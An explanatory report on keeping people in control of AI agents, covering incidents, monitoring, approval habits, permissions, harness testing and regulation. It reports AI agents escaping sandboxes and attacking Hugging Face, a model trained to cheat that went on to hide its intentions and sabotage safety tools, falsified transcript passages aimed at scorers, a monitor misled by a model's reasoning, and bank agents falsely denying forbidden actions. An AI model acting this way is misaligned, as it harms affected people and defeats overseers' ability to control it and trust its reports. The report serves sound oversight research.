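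Score-seeking may also lead to broader misalignment. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks after giving it information about ways to cheat. The model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, although no one had trained it to do these things. Anthropic had deliberately made cheating likely, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect, but it is a good reason not to dismiss cheating on tests as harmless.

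The latest results from controlled tests are more encouraging. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escaping its sandbox, though it is better at finding security flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Some of the improvement may reflect the newer model's greater awareness of being tested. A lower rate per run also doesn't guarantee fewer escapes, because the total depends on how much people use the model.

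### What do the incidents show?

Many people who work on AI safety see the incidents as a failure of alignment that will get worse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, summarise this view as a prediction that more capable agents will learn to reason covertly, making the incidents more common and more damaging. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

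Many security specialists instead blame the companies for basic negligence, because they gave hacking agents a route to the internet and didn't watch them closely. The companies' own findings support much of this. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

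Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", take a position between the two. They agree with the security specialists that these were primarily security failures and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they think security for AI agents, which researchers call AI control, is still an unsolved problem because agents keep getting more capable. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in control, which they expect to help more than the same investment in alignment. They don't accept that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and build defences against each.

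They now think they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. But they think the incidents support their belief that AI's dangers will appear gradually. Agents misbehaved openly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely.

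That argument has a weakness, because people can only count the incidents they discover. OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that Claude had broken into, the two it could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also learning to hide evidence, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. The agents aimed these passages at the test's scorer, not at people, but the passages would also mislead a person reading the transcript.

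Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that better control is the quickest way to prevent a repeat. Isolation works well for a test, which doesn't need the real internet, but less well for a personal agent that has to read mail and make payments. Safety there depends more on the model's own restraint. Misalignment can also weaken the controls. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

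Comparing models of different ability under the same safeguards could help settle the dispute. If more capable models broke rules more often, the pessimists would have a stronger case. UK AISI's results show no such trend, and in Anthropic's simulated version of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Another approach is to strengthen the safeguards around the same model, as OpenAI did when it found the hundredfold reduction. If serious incidents continued despite well-built controls, it would be hard to keep treating them mainly as a security problem. Evidence that agents deceived people to protect an aim that persisted across tasks would be more alarming than anything found so far.

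The causes are also uncertain. OpenAI's account relies on behaviour that became more common during training, which doesn't prove that particular tasks caused it, and Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retrain models with parts of the data removed. Retraining could show whether the cheating comes from broken tasks, which developers could repair, or whether models also learn it from sound tasks, which would be a much harder problem to fix.

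## How can people stay in charge of a running agent?

Developers don't yet know how to train agents that reliably stop at a limit, so people need ways to stop them. A person can approve every action, approve only the risky ones, watch and interrupt, or review the work afterwards. This table gives illustrative times for a hypothetical coding agent that takes 300 actions an hour, or one every 12 seconds.

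| Form of control | Person's time per hour of agent work | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 300 × 10 seconds = 50 minutes | Any harmful action, before it happens | People stop reading |
| Approving risky actions | 15 × 1 minute = 15 minutes | Actions the harness recognises as risky | Some risky actions look routine |
| Watching and interrupting | 6 × 1 minute = 6 minutes | An agent going in the wrong direction | A single action can take effect before anyone reacts |
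| Reviewing afterwards | 10 minutes for the finished work | Faults in the result, and mistakes that recur | It comes too late to prevent harm |

Approving every action also slows the agent, which has to wait for each answer. An hour's work takes 110 minutes, or three and a half hours if the person spends half a minute on each action.

Approving only risky actions takes much less of a person's time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of tool calls made through its API, the service other companies use to run its models, appear irreversible. That would be two or three an hour for this agent, few enough for a person to think about each one, but it is difficult to get the harness to recognise them.

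Someone who checks on an agent for one minute in every ten misses the 45 actions it takes in the other nine. Reviewing afterwards works well for code, because code usually affects nobody until someone adds it to the product. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the log has a 10% chance of seeing any particular bad action. If the agent made the same mistake 20 times, the reviewer has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

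*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends combining these methods according to how risky and reversible each action is, and requiring less approval as an agent proves reliable. Requiring less approval makes sense for common mistakes, but a good record is weak evidence about rare ones. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb from the section on tools, 1,000 actions without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate of 0.3%, at which this agent would cause almost one disaster an hour.

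### How people supervise agents in practice

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and command, but users could turn the prompts off. Anthropic's usage study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the product for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users.

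Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but they are weak evidence that users are preventing harm, because the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

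People supervised agents less on complex tasks. On Anthropic's API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in three months, to over 45 minutes. At 300 actions an hour, an agent would take 225 actions in a row in a 45-minute turn.

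Agents also stop by themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A model also has to recognise a reason to ask before it will stop, and in July's incidents Claude Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to continue.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They evidently paid more attention to some requests than to others. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe.

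Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring, and at some point a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent taking 300 actions an hour would produce 50 prompts in ten minutes.

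Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own systems. People may be more careful at work. But low stakes don't easily explain why refusals became rarer during a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents in GitHub projects. Between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about all code.

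Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they didn't measure code quality. They suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, which would be useful under either explanation.

The problem may get worse with time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long-term use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They want developers to give the needs of human supervisors the same priority as the abilities of agents.

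In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has a classifier approve tool calls in place of the user. It checks each call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may pay more attention to the prompts because they are rare.

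In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't work but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. His example is a project whose test instructions include downloading model files with a particular package. The command looks ordinary, but the package is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

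### Instructions and enforced limits

An enforced limit of the kind Willison prefers would have stopped Replit's agent from deleting Lemkin's database, where his instruction failed. The probability that a forbidden action happens is

*P*(action) = *P*(the model writes the tool call) × *P*(the call gets through)

An instruction in the prompt can lower only the first factor, how often the agent attempts a harmful action. Suppose that, with an instruction in place, an agent tries to delete a database in one run out of 1,000. Over 10,000 runs, it will delete about ten databases if nothing blocks it. A classifier that blocks 89% of the attempts reduces this to about one. If the agent's account has no permission to delete databases, the second factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is zero however often the agent tries.

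It also matters whether the harness or the operating system enforces a limit. A harness can check only the command it receives, so a rule against the delete command won't stop a Python script that deletes the same file. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed any Python program. The operating system applies its permissions to every program the agent starts, including Python scripts. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026) similarly argues that permissions and sandboxing must remain part of the infrastructure even as abilities move into models. People still have to set these limits up correctly, and in July's incidents some agents had internet access because of a configuration error.

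Suppose a company uses an agent to handle customer refunds. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent's account can refund at most €50 and open only the current customer's file. This limits the harm from each mistake, but the agent can still make a thousand wrong refunds of €49 unless the company also limits the total.

The company can make refunds reversible by holding each one for an hour before the money leaves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that take irreversible actions, and that people struggle to oversee agents working at superhuman speed. A stop switch doesn't undo a refund that has already been sent. With the delay, a person who notices a problem after forty minutes can still cancel the refund.

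A log of tool calls lets the company find every affected customer and work out what went wrong. The harness or the payment system should write the log somewhere the agent can't edit it.

Agent identity means giving the agent its own account instead of an employee's password. The log then shows whether the agent or the employee issued a refund, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. Tracing responsibility is harder when agents start subagents or work across companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for overseeing the whole chain. Even Anthropic can't currently tell reliably which requests to its API come from the same agent session. Identity also helps only while an agent uses its own account, because an agent that steals a password acts under someone else's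 name.

### Testing the model and harness together

The harness also affects how well an agent follows rules that no permission can enforce. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law on credit, payments, investments, privacy and money laundering. Four models each handled 156 customer cases in five harnesses. An agent passed a case if it broke no rule and did everything it was supposed to do, so wrongly refusing a customer was a failure.

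- The pipeline looked up all the relevant records in advance and gave the model a case file.
- The tool loop put the bank's manual in the prompt and let the model look things up itself.
- The search version removed the manual from the prompt, so the model had to search for the rules.
- The memory version added a long, harmless customer history to the tool loop.
- The reviewer version had the same model check each message and each action that changed something, before it went through.

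| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

The Qwen model was the best of the four with a reviewer (93.6%) and the worst when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). A bank that tested it in one harness and used it in the other would misjudge its behaviour. Part of the explanation is that the search sometimes missed the relevant rules. Across all four models, agents in the search harness broke rules in 17.1% of cases where the search had found no relevant section, compared with 10.3% where it had.

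The gap for the Qwen model is only 18 cases, though by Huyut's statistical test it is unlikely to be due to chance. Another model scored about the same in every harness, and the averages across models differed by less than five points. The evidence that harnesses affect different models differently is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard. Huyut also cites an experiment in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. Harness effects may therefore be small on average, but a bank has to know how its own combination of model and harness behaves. The models tested were also mid-sized, with reasoning switched off, and stronger ones might do better.

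Adding the reviewer to the tool loop cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without causing more wrongful refusals, although it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. Agents correctly handled the rule that customers have 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement in two thirds of cases, with or without the reviewer. The reviewer was the same model as the agent, so it probably miscounted the same dates. A few lines of code in the harness could count them correctly.

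In about 75 of the 287 cases where an agent broke a rule, it falsely told the customer that it hadn't taken the forbidden action. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then said that the deadline had passed and it couldn't help. Someone who checked only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The customers' scripted replies assumed a refusal and may have encouraged these denials, so the exact share is uncertain. But the result is a strong reason for auditors to read the log of actions.

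### When improvements arrive after the test

A test can also become outdated while the model's weights stay the same. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements such as tools, better prompts, agent harnesses and small amounts of extra training. They compared them using the compute-equivalent gain,

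CEG = *C*′ / *C*

where *C* is the computation that trained the original model, and *C*′ is how much a developer would have needed to reach the improved score by training a larger model instead.

On one mathematics test, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each problem and a second model picked the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26. Most of the improvements in the review had a gain above 5, and any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people who can't afford to train a leading model could therefore make an existing one more capable.

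Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should test models for dangerous abilities with the best available improvements, and still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. They also propose a safety buffer, in which precautions begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy included such a buffer by counting a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts.

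Their estimates are rough. They took the figures from the papers that introduced the improvements, where the tests may have been chosen to flatter the results. Most gains applied to a narrow range of tasks, and they expect diminishing returns from combining several improvements. The general point still holds for newer models, since two settings in the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

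Nobody knows how large a buffer would be enough. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can make do with a smaller one, because it can monitor how people use the model and restrict access if someone finds a dangerous improvement. It can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.

### What current rules apply to

The EU AI Act, which regulates both models and systems, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If a developer trained a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would let the model perform some tasks as well as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, but its training count would stay below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice the improvement.

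The Act's rules for a system depend on what people use it for. Systems on its high-risk list must keep logs and let human supervisors override or stop them. The supervisors must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. According to Huyut, these obligations now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027. A bank's credit-scoring system is on the list, but its customer-service agent isn't. The bank must still follow the ordinary rules on credit and payments when it uses the agent, because those rules apply to its conduct whatever software it uses.

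In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A Lawfare analysis in October described the result as licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. This scrutiny happens before release, so it can't cover a harness that a customer builds later. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the government tests models as agents.

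US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI when they revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026. British guidance covers AI only where banks use it in models. Huyut argues that banks should validate each combination of model and harness, which seems right given how much the Qwen model's results varied.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action. It thinks regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment supports the argument. Its standard would be harder to check than a rule requiring an approval button. Regulators could test whether it is met the way Anthropic tested its prompts, by planting a dangerous action and seeing whether anyone stops it. They would probably have to insist on oversight because, as *Regulating AI Agents* observes,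 it is costly and undermines the main attraction of agents, that they work on their own.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build the most independent agents at all. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides whether to continue a loop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond limits people have set.

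"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to make up for this. It gives the example of a false warning in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. A system with authority to respond by itself might have acted before anyone found the error.

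The definition of full autonomy needs care because Claude Code and Codex routinely write and run new code. They fall short of full autonomy only if their permissions and sandboxes work. The same agent could therefore be acceptable in a closed environment but count as fully autonomous on a computer where it can do anything.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it may be part of AGI, which could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater ability. A developer could give a very capable agent little freedom, or a weak one a lot. This view doesn't settle how much freedom is too much, and competition may still push developers to allow more.

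A ban on full autonomy would also not cover many poorly supervised agents. An agent that asks permission for everything is only semi-autonomous by this definition, even if its user has stopped reading the prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, people in that position stopped about one dangerous command in seven.
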